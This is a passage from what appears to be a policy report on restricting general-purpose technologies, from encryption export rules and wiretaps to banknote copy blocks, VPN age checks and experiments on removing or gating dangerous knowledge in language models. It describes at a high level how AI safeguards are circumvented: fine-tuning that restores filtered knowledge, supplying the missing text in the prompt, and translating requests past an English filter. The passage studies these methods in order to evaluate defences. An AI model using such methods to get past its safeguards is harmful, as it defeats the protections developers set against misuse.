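The share rose about a hundredfold in ten years. In 2025 police could not read the messages in 486 of the 525 wiretaps where they encountered encryption, or 93%. The number of encrypted wiretaps fell that year only because the total number of wiretaps fell faster. Much of the drop in the total came from the Drug Enforcement Administration, whose wiretaps fell from 1,157 to 416 after it cleared a backlog in 2024.

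Even 30% is probably too low. The courts received no matching data from prosecutors, who would normally report the encryption, for 329 of the 1,735 wiretaps that judges authorised. Without those wiretaps, the share is 37%.

The increase probably came mainly from popular messaging apps beginning to encrypt everything by default. WhatsApp finished rolling out encryption to all its users in April 2016. A suspect who would never have installed PGP now uses strong encryption without thinking about it. This fits Denning's argument in the 1990s that many criminals would use whatever was convenient, and it explains why the 2015 figures were a poor guide to later years.

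The reports understate the trouble that encryption causes, partly because they cannot include wiretaps that police never sought, expecting to hear nothing useful. The number of authorised wiretaps fell by 58% between 2015 and 2025. Some of that decline may be due to police giving up on wiretaps, but changes in drug enforcement could also explain much of it, since almost all the decline was in cases where prosecutors listed narcotics as the most serious offence.

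The reports also omit searches of locked phones, since police don't need a wiretap to search a phone they have seized. Mercatus Center (2016) cited the wiretap figures for 2001 to 2014 in discussing the FBI's best-known dispute with Apple, but that dispute concerned a locked iPhone, so low wiretap figures were weak evidence against the FBI's position. U.S. Courts' *2025 Wiretap Report* (2026) explains that intercepts under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act are also excluded, so the figures don't cover the spying that export controls mainly protected.

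A wiretap that encounters encryption may still produce evidence. Police may be unable to read a suspect's app messages but able to hear ordinary phone calls, or build the case from informants and bank records. Wiretap investigations led to 5,633 arrests in 2025, slightly more than in 2024, although convictions fell by 30% to 503. Neither change is strong evidence about encryption's effects, because cases often take years to reach court. To measure the harm, researchers would have to follow similar investigations with and without readable messages.

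### What police did instead

Police have sometimes got around encryption by breaking into a service that criminals use, or by running one themselves, without weakening encryption for everyone else.

EncroChat sold modified phones for about €1,000 and charged €1,500 for every six months of service. French police began investigating it in 2017 because they kept finding the phones during operations against organised crime. They traced its servers to France and eventually read users' messages. Eurojust's *Dismantling encrypted criminal EncroChat communications leads to over 6 500 arrests* (2023) reports that investigators obtained more than 115 million conversations from an estimated 60,000 users. By June 2023, three years after the operation, police had made 6,558 arrests, authorities had seized or frozen almost €900 million, and courts had imposed 7,134 years in prison. Courts were still sentencing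 people in October 2026, when, according to 4ni's *Dunmurry Man Jailed For EncroChat-Linked Drugs Offences* (2026), a Belfast court jailed a man whose home police had searched in June 2020.

The FBI went further with ANOM and secretly ran the messaging network itself. The idea came after the FBI broke up Phantom Secure, an encrypted phone company, in 2018. Courthouse News reports that the breakup left about 20,000 users looking for another platform. The FBI arranged for criminals to sell ANOM phones to one another and received copies of the messages.

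*All Extradited Distributors of ANOM Hardened Encrypted Devices Plead Guilty*, a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of California last updated in February 2025, reports the results of the investigation. More than 300 criminal groups used ANOM, on over 12,000 devices in 100 countries. Agents catalogued more than 27 million messages, and the investigation led to about 1,200 arrests and the seizure of more than 12 tons of cocaine. A federal court refused the defendants' request to exclude the ANOM evidence.

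ANOM also provides a rare direct measurement of substitution. It had 3,000 active users until police dismantled Sky, a rival service, in March 2021. By June it had about 9,000, according to FBI documents that Corder, Perry and Spagat described for the Associated Press. So thousands of people who had just seen police break one service bought phones for another within three months. We can't calculate a substitution rate, because some of the new users may not have come from Sky, and some Sky users may have switched to ordinary apps.

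These customers were willing to pay for secrecy. An EncroChat phone with a year's service cost €4,000, at a time when free encrypted apps were easy to find. Restricting ordinary apps would have done little to stop them. But switching did not always put them out of reach, because gathering on services made for criminals gave police a few targets that held a huge amount of evidence.

The arrest figures come from the agencies that ran the operations, and nobody knows how many of those people police would have caught anyway. The operations also took years and needed some luck, such as EncroChat's servers being in France. They are a poor replacement for wiretaps in ordinary cases, where one suspect may be using an app that two billion law-abiding people also use. They can also be intrusive. The EncroChat investigators collected messages across the whole network before they knew who most of its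 users were. Still, the operations show that police can reach organised criminals without weakening encryption for everyone.

### Weak modes that outlived the export rules

When a browser connects securely to a website, the two first agree on an encryption method that both support. In the 1990s, websites had to work with both the export and domestic versions of American browsers, so the designers of the web's encryption standards included weak "export" modes alongside the strong ones.

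The 2000 rules removed the need for these modes, but many servers kept accepting them, because removing a mode might cut off a customer with old software. Keeping it seemed harmless, since modern browsers would always ask for something stronger. But in 2015 and 2016 researchers found three flaws, named FREAK, Logjam and DROWN, that let an attacker use the old weak encryption against people with modern software. In the first two, someone who could tamper with a connection could push it into the weak mode without either side noticing.

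FREAK and Logjam involved 512-bit public keys. Public-key methods need much longer keys than DES, because an attacker can use mathematics to avoid trying every possible key. Breaking a 512-bit key was very difficult in the early 1990s, but by 2015 anyone could break a server's export key for about $100 of computing, according to Adrian's *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography*.

Logjam could take even less work for each victim. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) reports a week of calculations for a mathematical setting that 82% of the vulnerable sites shared. The researchers could then break an individual connection in about a minute.

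The researchers measured the damage by connecting to servers across the internet and recording which methods each would accept:

| Flaw | Servers in the scan | Share at first | Share later |
|---|---|---|---|
| FREAK | Browser-trusted web servers | 36.7% (3 March 2015) | 6.5% (10 March 2015), 1.8% (25 March 2016) |
| Logjam | Secure sites among the top million | 8.4% (March 2015) | About 1% of servers (August 2016) |
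| Logjam | Browser-trusted web servers | 3.4% (early 2015) | About 1% of servers (August 2016) |
| DROWN | All secure web servers | 33% (1 March 2016) | 28% (26 March 2016) |
| DROWN | Browser-trusted web servers | 22% (1 March 2016) | 16% (26 March 2016) |

A browser-trusted server has a certificate, a digital document proving its identity, that browsers accept. The FREAK figures show how many of these servers supported the weak mode, but a successful attack also needed a browser with a particular bug. For Logjam, only 539,000 of the top million sites offered secure connections, so 8.4% was about 45,000 sites. The researchers report that 3.4% of browser-trusted servers were vulnerable, but elsewhere in the same paper they report that 4.9% supported the weak mode. Email was worse than the web. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015) report on their website explaining Logjam that 14.8% of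 servers for one common mail protocol were vulnerable.

The later Logjam figure comes from a Threatpost (2016) interview with Adrian, then a graduate student at the University of Michigan. The article does not specify which group of servers the figure covers. It also reports that the share of servers vulnerable to DROWN fell from 33% to 16%, but the first number covers all web servers and the second covers only browser-trusted ones. Within either group, the share fell much less.

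Operators fixed FREAK quickly because they only had to switch off a mode. DROWN was harder to fix because it worked through SSLv2, an encryption standard from 1995 that had been in normal use for only about a year. 17% of secure web servers still accepted SSLv2, but 33% were vulnerable because many shared a key with another machine that accepted it. A company with a modern website could therefore be exposed by a forgotten mail server, even one in another country.

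The scans measured how many servers were exposed, not how much harm resulted. Adrian told Threatpost that attackers probably hadn't used any of the flaws, though governments might have used FREAK. The percentages also count a rarely visited website the same as a busy one. The proven harm is therefore mostly the work of finding and repairing millions of servers, plus a risk that users faced for years without knowing.

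The export rules were one of several causes. FREAK also depended on programming mistakes, Logjam on a flaw in the design of a standard, and DROWN on a standard that experts already considered broken for other reasons. The standards committee also deserves some blame, because it wrote export modes into a new version in 1999, when the rules were already collapsing. But without the rules, nobody would have had a reason to create these modes. Adrian even says that FREAK would not have existed if the government had lifted the rules earlier.

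The simple test of a restriction leaves out this harm, since it counts only the harmless requests blocked while the restriction is in force. The 40-bit limit lasted less than eight years, but the weak modes remained common for another 15, in the United States as well as abroad. A developer that weakened an AI model for export could create a similar problem if other companies built products around the weak version and kept it after the rule ended.

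### Supply, use and lasting cost

The product surveys and wiretap reports together undermine the simplest substitution argument, that a restriction achieves nothing once alternatives exist. Hundreds of encryption products were available in 2015, many of them free, yet police encountered encryption in only 13 of 4,148 wiretaps. Most suspects apparently did not bother to use it. Encryption became a common obstacle only after it was built into the apps they already used.

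Police may have avoided tapping people they knew used encryption, which would leave careful criminals out of the 2015 figures. EncroChat's 60,000 users suggest that there were many such criminals a few years later. So although the low figure is good evidence about the suspects police chose to tap, it is poor evidence about the most careful ones.

The cost and benefit test needs a different estimate for each group. Among people willing to spend €4,000 on a phone, the share who would switch to another tool is probably close to 100%. Among ordinary suspects, the share was apparently low while encryption took some effort to install, so a limit on default encryption could have kept many of their messages readable. This supports the police's case more than Schneier and colleagues allow. It supports restrictions on AI translation much less, since even a lazy misuser can find a free translation tool.

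The internet scans are evidence against weakening defaults. A weaker default affects ordinary suspects because it affects everyone, and the scans found that some of the weakness remained long after the policy had ended. None of the three sets of numbers shows whether easier access for police was worth the loss of security. The 486 unreadable wiretaps of 2025 might include one from a murder case that police solved by other means and one from a drug case that they lost, and the 45,000 websites exposed to Logjam may never have had a victim.

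## Comparisons with limits on copying, hacking tools, hardware and VPNs

Encryption may be an unusual case. Governments and companies have limited other general-purpose tools because some people misuse them, with widely varying results. Many printers and image editors have blocked the copying of banknotes for more than twenty years, and most of their users have probably never noticed. In 2015 the US government proposed requiring licences to export certain hacking tools, but abandoned that draft about two months later.

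### Banknotes

Colour copiers and scanners began to worry central banks in the early 1990s. According to Currency News, the central banks of the rich countries in the G10 set up a study group that grew into the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group (CBCDG). The CBCDG now has 36 members, according to its page *About CBCDG*.

The group's Counterfeit Deterrence System relies on a digital watermark, a pattern that designers add to a note's artwork. Software in a scanner, printer or image editor checks for the pattern. If the software finds it, it stops the job and refers the user to a website about the rules for reproducing money. Because the central bank has already marked what it wants to protect, the software doesn't have to determine what the user intends or whether a picture looks like money.

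The central banks needed only a few companies to cooperate. *Basic statement about companies deploying CDS*, a confidential draft that the central banks apparently wrote in 2003, reports that all the major inkjet printer manufacturers were taking part voluntarily. The banks gave the industry the detection code for free, and Adobe first included it in Photoshop in October 2003, according to Route Fifty's *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters* (2004). The draft describes the modest aim of raising the "cost, time, and visibility" of counterfeiting with a computer.

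It is hard to tell how much counterfeiting the system prevents. The National Research Council's *Is That Real?* (2006) reports that notes made with digital equipment rose from less than 1% of the fakes detected in the United States in 1995 to 54% in 2005. By 2014 the share was nearly 60%, according to Secret Service figures in Nextgov's *How Inkjet Printers Are Changing the Art of Counterfeit Money* (2014). The system did not end home counterfeiting, although the share might have risen further without it.

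Fake notes nevertheless became rarer. Judson (2025), in *Estimating the Volume of Counterfeit U.S. Currency in Circulation*, estimates that about one in 80,000 notes in the United States was counterfeit in 2023, down from one in 10,000 in 2005. She thinks more secure notes and better public education probably explain at least part of the fall, and does not mention the blocks in printers. Nearly 90% of the fakes in denominations of $20 or less were low quality, the kind people typically make on inkjet printers or copiers, so either many devices lack the block or many counterfeiters get around it.

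Europe had a similar decline. The National Research Council cites an estimate of 65 fakes per million euro notes in the mid-2000s, while the European Central Bank's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025* (2026) reports 14 per million. Euro notes gained better security features in the meantime, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the blocks either.

The National Research Council concluded that the blocks "undoubtedly deter casual counterfeiting" but would not stop a determined hacker. It offered no measurement, but the claim is plausible, and a limit that burdens people so little does not have to prevent much crime to be worthwhile.

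The system had some drawbacks. Adobe did not tell its customers about it, and admitted it existed after one of them complained that Photoshop behaved oddly with an image of a $20 bill. CRN's *Adobe Quietly Incorporated Government-Developed Anti-counterfeit Measures*, an Associated Press story from 2004, describes message boards full of complaints about censorship. Some customers feared that Adobe would block copyrighted or adult images next. But Schneier, who later surveyed the world's encryption products and opposed back doors in them, praised the system.

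The block is also stricter than the law in many countries. American law allows people to print pictures of money if, for example, the picture is one-sided and much larger or smaller than a real note. Photoshop can't check what size a picture will be printed, so it refuses to open any detailed image of a protected note. Ripps, a user of the 2026 version, complained in *photoshop refuses to open an image that shows money in it* that this went well beyond what the law required. Artists and advertisers lose some legitimate uses, although the US government offers authorised images for download.

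Dangerous text has no watermark like the one that identifies a banknote, so a filter on an AI model has to classify requests by their meaning and will make mistakes that a banknote detector avoids. The limit on copying banknotes also left printers able to print everything else.

### Copyright and the ban on circumvention tools

Section 1201 of US copyright law, which Congress passed in 1998, protects the digital locks on films, games and software. It forbids breaking a lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. It also forbids making or selling a tool if its main purpose is to break such locks, if it has little other commercial use, or if the seller markets it for that purpose. A debugger can help someone break a lock, but it remains legal because its main purpose is to let programmers examine how software runs.

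Congress expected the ban to block some legitimate uses, so it created a process for granting exemptions. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress decides who may break which locks, on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the U.S. Copyright Office. People who want an exemption must show that the ban is more likely than not to harm their lawful use of a particular class of works in the next three years. The Register also considers the effects on research, teaching and the market for the works, according to the Federal Register's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024).

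The number of exemptions has grown from two in 2000 to more than two dozen in 2024, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024). They cover professors who show film clips, patients who want the data from their own medical devices, and owners of 3D printers who want to use another company's material. In 2024 the Librarian added one for repairing kitchen equipment in shops and restaurants, after petitioners gave soft-serve ice cream machines as an example. Congress was trying to stop piracy, but manufacturers had put software and locks into all sorts of products.

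The growing list shows that the process can correct an overbroad ban, but slowly and at some expense to the people the ban harms. The 2024 round took 16 months from the first notice to the final rule. An exemption also lapses if nobody asks to renew it, as happened in 2024 to one that let people with physical disabilities break the locks on video games to use other controllers.

An exemption does not allow anyone to sell the tool, either. A farmer may legally bypass the lock on a tractor to repair it, but has to find or write the software to do so. People still find copying tools more than 25 years after the ban, though the ban has probably kept them out of ordinary shops. For example, the Organization for Transformative Works, which represents fans who make videos from existing films, submitted an academic's account of why these fans prefer footage copied from DVDs and Blu-ray discs.

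In the 2024 round, researchers asked to exempt good-faith research into the trustworthiness of AI models, such as testing them for racial bias or harmful answers. Some of this research involves jailbreaks. The Register, Shira Perlmutter, recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian refused it.

The refusal did not make jailbreak research illegal. Perlmutter found the research valuable and probably non-infringing, and thought that section 1201 probably did not apply to it. The researchers' main difficulty was that AI companies could close their accounts, and a copyright exemption cannot force a company to let someone use its servers. Perlmutter also worried that an exemption would suggest that similar research without one was unlawful. A Copyright Office official told IPWatchdog that the refusal was not a judgement on the research itself (*Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security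 Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024).

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the Register, supported an exemption. It agreed with her about most of the research, but thought that using a jailbreak to extract a model's hidden instructions could count as breaking a lock. It also accepted researchers' statements that the law discouraged them. Perlmutter replied that nobody had identified a specific project that section 1201 had stopped. Abandoned projects leave little evidence, so her standard is hard to meet, but the researchers' submissions cited several published studies that had tested jailbreaks on commercial models.

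For now, AI companies' terms of service probably restrict this research more than copyright law does. A company can fix that by promising not to ban researchers who act in good faith, without waiting for the next round of copyright exemptions in 2027.

### Intrusion software

In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which had replaced CoCom, agreed to control exports related to "intrusion software". They were responding to reports that repressive governments had bought Western surveillance technology and used it against their own citizens. Ruohonen and Kimppa note in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (2019) that there was little public discussion beforehand.

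The text defined intrusion software as software designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and then to take or change data or make a program follow outside instructions. The members controlled products for creating, operating or delivering this software, and the technical knowledge needed to develop it, but not the software itself.

Security researchers need the same knowledge. Someone who finds a flaw in a program can best prove that it is real by writing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. An exploit written as a warning may do exactly what a criminal's would. Under a literal reading of the control, an American researcher could need a licence before explaining a flaw to a foreign colleague in the same office or to the foreign company that had to fix it, which would leave the flaw open in the meantime.

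In May 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed rules to implement the control, with almost no exceptions for defensive work. It received more than 250 comments, nearly all critical. Google warned that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. By the end of July the department had promised to rewrite the rules, and in 2016 the United States asked the other members to renegotiate the control.

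Many other members had already adopted the control, and it caused trouble there too. In 2015 HP found the export rules too complicated to comply with, so it withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo that offered researchers prizes for demonstrating flaws in phones.

In December 2017 the members exempted knowledge that people share to report a flaw or respond to a cyberattack. They also narrowed the wording about operating and communicating with intrusion software to "command and control", which better describes how a spyware company's customer directs an attack. The United States published its own rules in October 2021, and they took effect in March 2022.

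It is unclear whether the control protected many dissidents. Wassenaar members cannot veto one another's sales, so each government decides which to allow and can license spyware for a friendly regime. Israel, home of the spyware company NSO Group, is not a member, although it uses similar control lists. The revised text does much less harm to researchers, but the members took four years to agree on it, and the United States took more than eight to put the control into effect.

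### Cold War hardware and satellites

CoCom's controls on computers and machine tools are the usual example of export controls that worked. Its 17 members could veto one another's exports to the Soviet bloc. Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* concludes that "for all intents and purposes, it worked", despite decades of smuggling and weak enforcement.

In the best-known violation of CoCom's export limits, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied equipment in the early 1980s that helped the Soviet Union make quieter submarines. The Norwegian paperwork described it as spare parts for a civilian plant, while Japanese officials recorded the machines as older models that CoCom did not restrict. The suppliers also updated and adjusted the software at the Soviet sites between 1982 and 1984. Buyers of complicated hardware often need such continuing help,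 which gives investigators more chances to notice an illegal sale than when someone downloads a program, which they need to get only once.

The Soviet Union also wasted much of the technology it obtained. Galeev and Sastry found in Soviet archives that a truck factory, military plants, the state tourism agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee might all pursue the same IBM computer. It's therefore hard to say how much of the Soviet lag in computing was due to CoCom and how much to central planning. Galeev and Sastry also suggest that CoCom's results may have been mixed, even under nearly ideal conditions. The controls probably made Soviet computing more expensive and slower to develop, though the country would have struggled anyway.

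American satellite controls had a very different result. Until 1997 the United States let China launch American-made satellites. China learned to build better rockets, but dozens of American experts watched its launches. The United States then blocked exports of satellites and their parts to China, including European satellites with American components. James Lewis, writing for CEPA, a research institute in Washington, says that European governments responded by subsidising their own component makers. Manufacturers advertised satellites as "ITAR-free", meaning they had no parts covered by the American munitions rules. American companies lost market share, some small suppliers left the business, and China kept improving its rockets.

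Lewis gives no figures and does not separate the effect of the controls from that of the subsidies, which Europe might have paid anyway to build up its own industry. But Congress eventually accepted much of the criticism, and in 2014 most commercial satellites moved back to the Commerce Department's less strict controls.

Satellites and Cold War computers were both expensive physical goods made by a few manufacturers. America's allies also wanted to keep computers from the Soviet Union, whereas the satellite rules restricted the allies' own exports and gave them a reason to replace American parts.

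### Numerical lines and tests of purpose

In *We Need a Drastic Rethink on Export Controls for AI*, Dave Aitel, the founder of a computer security company, argues that exporters generally prefer a numerical limit because they can tell whether a product is over it. For example, a rule might allow exports of chips with 15-nanometre features and forbid those with 7-nanometre features.

But a numerical limit becomes outdated. In the 1990s the United States limited exports of fast computers and chips based on their theoretical operations per second. Lewis writes that chips improved so quickly that officials had to keep raising the limit to match what foreign companies offered, and that a buyer could combine several permitted chips to get the power of a forbidden one. The 40-bit limit on encryption keys became outdated in much the same way.

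Without a numerical limit, officials have to describe the product or its use. In January 2020 the Commerce Department began requiring licences for certain software that trains an AI system to find objects in aerial and satellite images. The rule listed four features, including a graphical interface for marking examples and a step that adjusts the images for colour, scale and rotation. Aitel pointed out that almost any program that trains image recognition would have most of these features, and that the same code might work on medical scans or computer games. He concluded that the more generally useful a technology is, the less a control on any one use achieves.

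That seems right for controls meant to keep a technology away from a foreign government, which can get it under another label. It is less convincing for rules based on what a seller promotes. Section 1201 bans tools that are mainly for breaking digital locks or are sold for that purpose, but it doesn't ban debuggers. The 2013 control on intrusion software was based on what code could do, so it also covered people who repair security flaws.

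A rule modelled on section 1201 would clearly allow an AI model to translate, since hardly anyone uses translation mainly to get around safeguards. It could still cover a service that someone advertises as a way to jailbreak other companies' models. If a rule modelled on the 2013 control covered any model able to put a request into a form that a filter misses, it would cover every model that translates well.

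There is no obvious number to use instead. A government could limit the computing power used to train a model, but this would restrict all of the model's skills together, and small models can already translate.

### VPNs after age checks

VPNs raise almost the same question as translation, because they are ordinary tools that also help people get around a safeguard. A virtual private network sends a user's internet traffic through a server somewhere else, so the user appears to be where the server is. Companies use VPNs to protect staff who work from home, and people in censored countries use them to read the news. VPNs also help users avoid an age check that applies in only one country or state.

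Britain began requiring pornography sites to check their users' ages on 25 July 2025. Proton, a Swiss VPN company, reported that its hourly British sign-ups rose by more than 1,400%. That figure is a poor guide to total use, since it compares a sudden rush with an ordinary hour. The regulator Ofcom estimated that the number of people in Britain using VPN apps each day rose from about 650,000 before the rule to a peak of more than 1.4 million in August, then fell to about 900,000 in November, losing about two-thirds of the increase. Nobody knows how many of the new users were children and how many were adults who did not want to show a pornography site their identity documents.

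People also had an easier way around age checks than a VPN, which was to use a site that didn't have them. In *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025), Lang and colleagues studied Google searches in American states that had passed age-check laws. Searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51%, while searches for the largest site that did not rose by 48%. Searches for VPNs rose by 24%. These percentages start from different baselines, so they don't show how many people took each route, but a limit on VPNs would not stop users from moving to a site without age checks.

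In August 2025 Rachel de Souza, the Children's Commissioner for England, called VPNs a loophole and urged the government to require age checks for them. In January 2026 the House of Lords voted 207 to 159 to ban companies from providing VPNs to people under 18. The government opposed the amendment and wanted to consult first. In March it opened a consultation, partly on whether to restrict children's use of VPNs. Both proposals would have let adults keep using VPNs, but adults would have had to give proof of age to the companies they paid to protect their privacy.

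American proposals put more of the burden on websites and internet providers. A Wisconsin bill would have required pornography sites to block visitors who used VPNs, but legislators removed that requirement in February 2026. A Michigan bill introduced in September 2025 would have required internet providers to block VPNs and similar tools. A 2026 Utah law holds sites responsible for checking the age of anyone physically in Utah, even if a VPN makes them appear to be elsewhere. It also forbids covered sites from explaining how to use a VPN to avoid the checks.

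A site usually can't tell whether a VPN user is in Utah. To be sure of complying with Utah's law, it would have to block all VPN users or check the age of every visitor. The law leaves VPNs legal but could make them less useful to people outside the state, much as the encryption export rules weakened products inside the United States.

### Features and outcomes

| Limit | Suppliers | Physical or copyable | Target | Where the line falls | Allied agreement | Outcome |
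|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknote detection | Few | Both | Narrow | A mark on the note | Yes | Lasting and cheap, but its effect on counterfeiting is unmeasured |
| Section 1201's ban on tools | Many | Copyable | Fairly narrow | The tool's main purpose | Partial, through copyright treaties | Tools still circulate, and the wider law needs over two dozen exemptions |
| Intrusion software | Many | Copyable | General | What the software does | Yes, but each member decides | Caught defenders, so members rewrote it |
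| CoCom hardware | Few | Physical | Broad lists | Mostly technical specifications | Yes, with vetoes | Probably slowed Soviet computing |
| US satellite controls | Few | Physical | Broad | Any American part | No | Helped foreign rivals |
| VPN proposals | Many | Copyable | General | The user's age or location | No | Mostly not in force by spring 2026 |

The limits that lasted with tolerable drawbacks applied to technology with few suppliers and had broad agreement among the governments or central banks involved. Limits on general, copyable software ran into trouble with legitimate users, regardless of what allies had agreed.

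This pattern can suggest conditions for success but can't prove them. Five yes-or-no features can combine in 32 ways, and six cases cover at most six of those. The features also tend to occur together, because physical goods are harder to make and so usually have fewer suppliers. The cases were chosen because their outcomes differ, and others might fit the pattern less well. For instance, the American limits on fast computers in the 1990s covered physical goods and had a clear numerical line, yet they kept going out of date.

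Some of these outcomes are also less certain than others. The claim that CoCom succeeded depends on a guess about how Soviet computing would have developed without it, and the case against the satellite controls comes largely from a critic of export controls. The harm to security researchers is easier to establish because Wassenaar's own members agreed to change the text.

AI translation has many suppliers, spreads as copyable software and has general uses, so restricting it would be more like restricting VPNs than restricting the copying of banknotes. A few frontier models still run only on their makers' servers, and until others can match them, their most advanced capabilities share some features with Cold War hardware.

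## Experiments on removing, gating and filtering what models can do

Instead of weakening a model's general skills, developers can leave dangerous subjects out of the training data, confine them to parts of the model that can be switched off, or use a classifier to check requests and answers. Researchers have tested all three methods and compared the results with ordinary models. Most of the models were small, and researchers often used harmless subjects in place of dangerous ones, so the experiments are better evidence of how the methods differ than of how much harm each would prevent.

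### Leaving dangerous subjects out of the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models from scratch on data with and without text related to biological threats. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (weights) and trained on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

The filter first searched every document for terms on a list of suspicious words. More than 90% of documents passed and went straight into the training data. A small classifier could then check the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training data. Even with the classifier, filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

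The researchers tested the models on multiple-choice questions about facts that are harmless in themselves but close to bioweapons research. Always picking the longest answer would have scored 46%, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the models could not compare the options, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The filtered models showed no overall loss in general knowledge or common sense.

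O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a chosen set of texts. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of a dangerous subject. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the knowledge in the filtered models.

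This is strong protection by the standards of the field, but the whole attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material would be harder for an attacker to get than computing power. As a rough guide, they note that the fairly harmless test questions and related datasets cost over $200,000 to make.

The filtered models also answered well when the prompt included a scientific abstract containing the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues argue that someone who can already find the text gains little from a model that reads it. That is true of an expert, but a novice may gain a lot from having a difficult paper explained.

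Filtering can be more precise when it removes individual tokens instead of whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge but keep the neighbouring subject of biology, in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents only reduced performance to that of a model trained with about 1/30 of the computing power.

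The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. They also did slightly worse in biology, but not measurably worse in other sciences or the humanities. Removing a subject therefore mainly disadvantages people who work in that subject or a closely related one.

Some researchers have worried that a model must know about a danger to refuse to help with it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to decline medical questions. The models that had never seen medical tokens declined these questions about twice as often as the ordinary model, and did not become noticeably more likely to decline other questions. Removing whole documents worked badly, because models trained that way refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

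The main practical difficulty is finding the text to remove. Siddiqui and colleagues argue that a developer must identify nearly all the text that gives rise to a capability, and must retrain the model if it missed too much. Rathi and Radford agree that labelling errors weaken the filter, but they found that even a poor classifier worked well if they set it to remove more text and used enough computing power for training. This setting also removes more harmless text.

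### Why filtering suits virology better than translation

O'Brien and colleagues think that filtering works on precise facts, which come from a small share of documents. It works less well on tendencies such as producing abusive text, which need no special knowledge. Translation does not fit neatly into either category, though it also depends heavily on a small share of the data. In an experiment by Shao and colleagues, leaving out the 2% of documents that mixed languages more than halved translation scores.

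But the weakened models could still work across languages. When Shao and colleagues gave them a passage in one language and a question in another, the average score fell from 30.4 to 27.5 on one test and rose from 21.7 to 23.2 on a second. Much of the damage was to what the models wrote. When asked for a German translation, the weakened model produced German only 44% of the time, compared with 87% for the ordinary model, and otherwise mostly repeated the English.

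People who wanted translations were worse off, but the models could still understand German, which is what lets a German request get past an English filter. The models were small and the languages closely related, so the result may not hold for a language like Burmese.

Removing translation ability from a finished model looks no easier. In *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) searched two 8-billion-parameter models for the attention heads (components that pass information between words) that mattered most for translation. Some of the same heads ranked near the top for all 56 pairings of eight languages, including Turkish, Arabic and Hindi.

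When the researchers disabled the ten most helpful heads for each target language, translation scores fell about twice as much as when they disabled random heads in the same layers. The models also got worse at choosing the right answers to general-knowledge questions, which involves no translation. The effect on a grammar test was smaller, so translation and other abilities only partly share these heads.

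Brinton and colleagues also taught two models more Xhosa, a South African language. They trained one version of each model on Xhosa sentences paired with English translations, and another mostly on Xhosa text, with some English, French and German but no translations. Meta's Llama 3.1 improved its score for translating Xhosa into English from 16.8 to 24.9 with the paired sentences and to 24.8 with the unpaired text. For a smaller model, TinyAya, the unpaired text produced 73% of the gain from paired sentences.

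These results are compatible with those of Shao and colleagues, because the models may have seen many translations in their original training. But they mean that withholding translations later achieves little, since improving a model's Xhosa will probably improve its Xhosa translation too.

Models can also pick up a language from documents written mostly in another one. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. A developer that wanted to remove French would have to find those phrases, and the resulting model would be of little use to French speakers, whereas removing virology would not affect most customers.

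### Confining knowledge to removable modules

Filtering makes a model equally ignorant for everyone, including vaccine researchers. A developer could train a second model for them, but training a frontier model even once is extremely expensive. The technology company AE Studio, working with Anthropic, developed a method called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) to get the effect of several filtered models from one training run. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, describe how it works:

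1. The developer sorts the training text into general material and a few dual-use subjects, such as virology.
2. It adds a small module for each subject to every layer of the model.
3. On general text, the main part of the model learns as usual. Now and then the developer also switches on a random module, so that the finished model will work well with modules on or off.
4. On virology text, the main part and the virology module make predictions together. The module learns from all of this text, while the main part learns from only some of it. The other modules stay off.
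5. After training, the developer can delete the virology module from the public version and keep it in a version for approved laboratories.

In each modified layer, the output is

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_1(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_{i=2}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $h_{\text{in}}$ is the input, $E_1$ is the main part, the other $E_i$ are the modules, and $m_i$ is 1 for a module that is on and 0 for one that is off. Switching a module off removes its term from the sum.

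In the experiment on realistic data in Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the main part still learned from dual-use text about half the time, so some of the knowledge could leak into it. The paper simplifies the method when it describes the main part as frozen during step 4.

Roland and colleagues scored each model by comparing it with an ordinary model at various points in its training. A score of 0.5 on virology means the model predicts virology text as well as the ordinary model did halfway through training.

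The first experiment used a tiny model trained on children's stories sorted into 48 topics. GRAM averaged 0.95 on the topics it was meant to keep, and separately filtered models averaged 0.96. In one configuration without the module for stories about deadlines, GRAM scored 0.61 on that topic, against 0.65 for filtering. Both scores are well above zero because a model never trained on stories about deadlines can still predict much of their text from general patterns in English.

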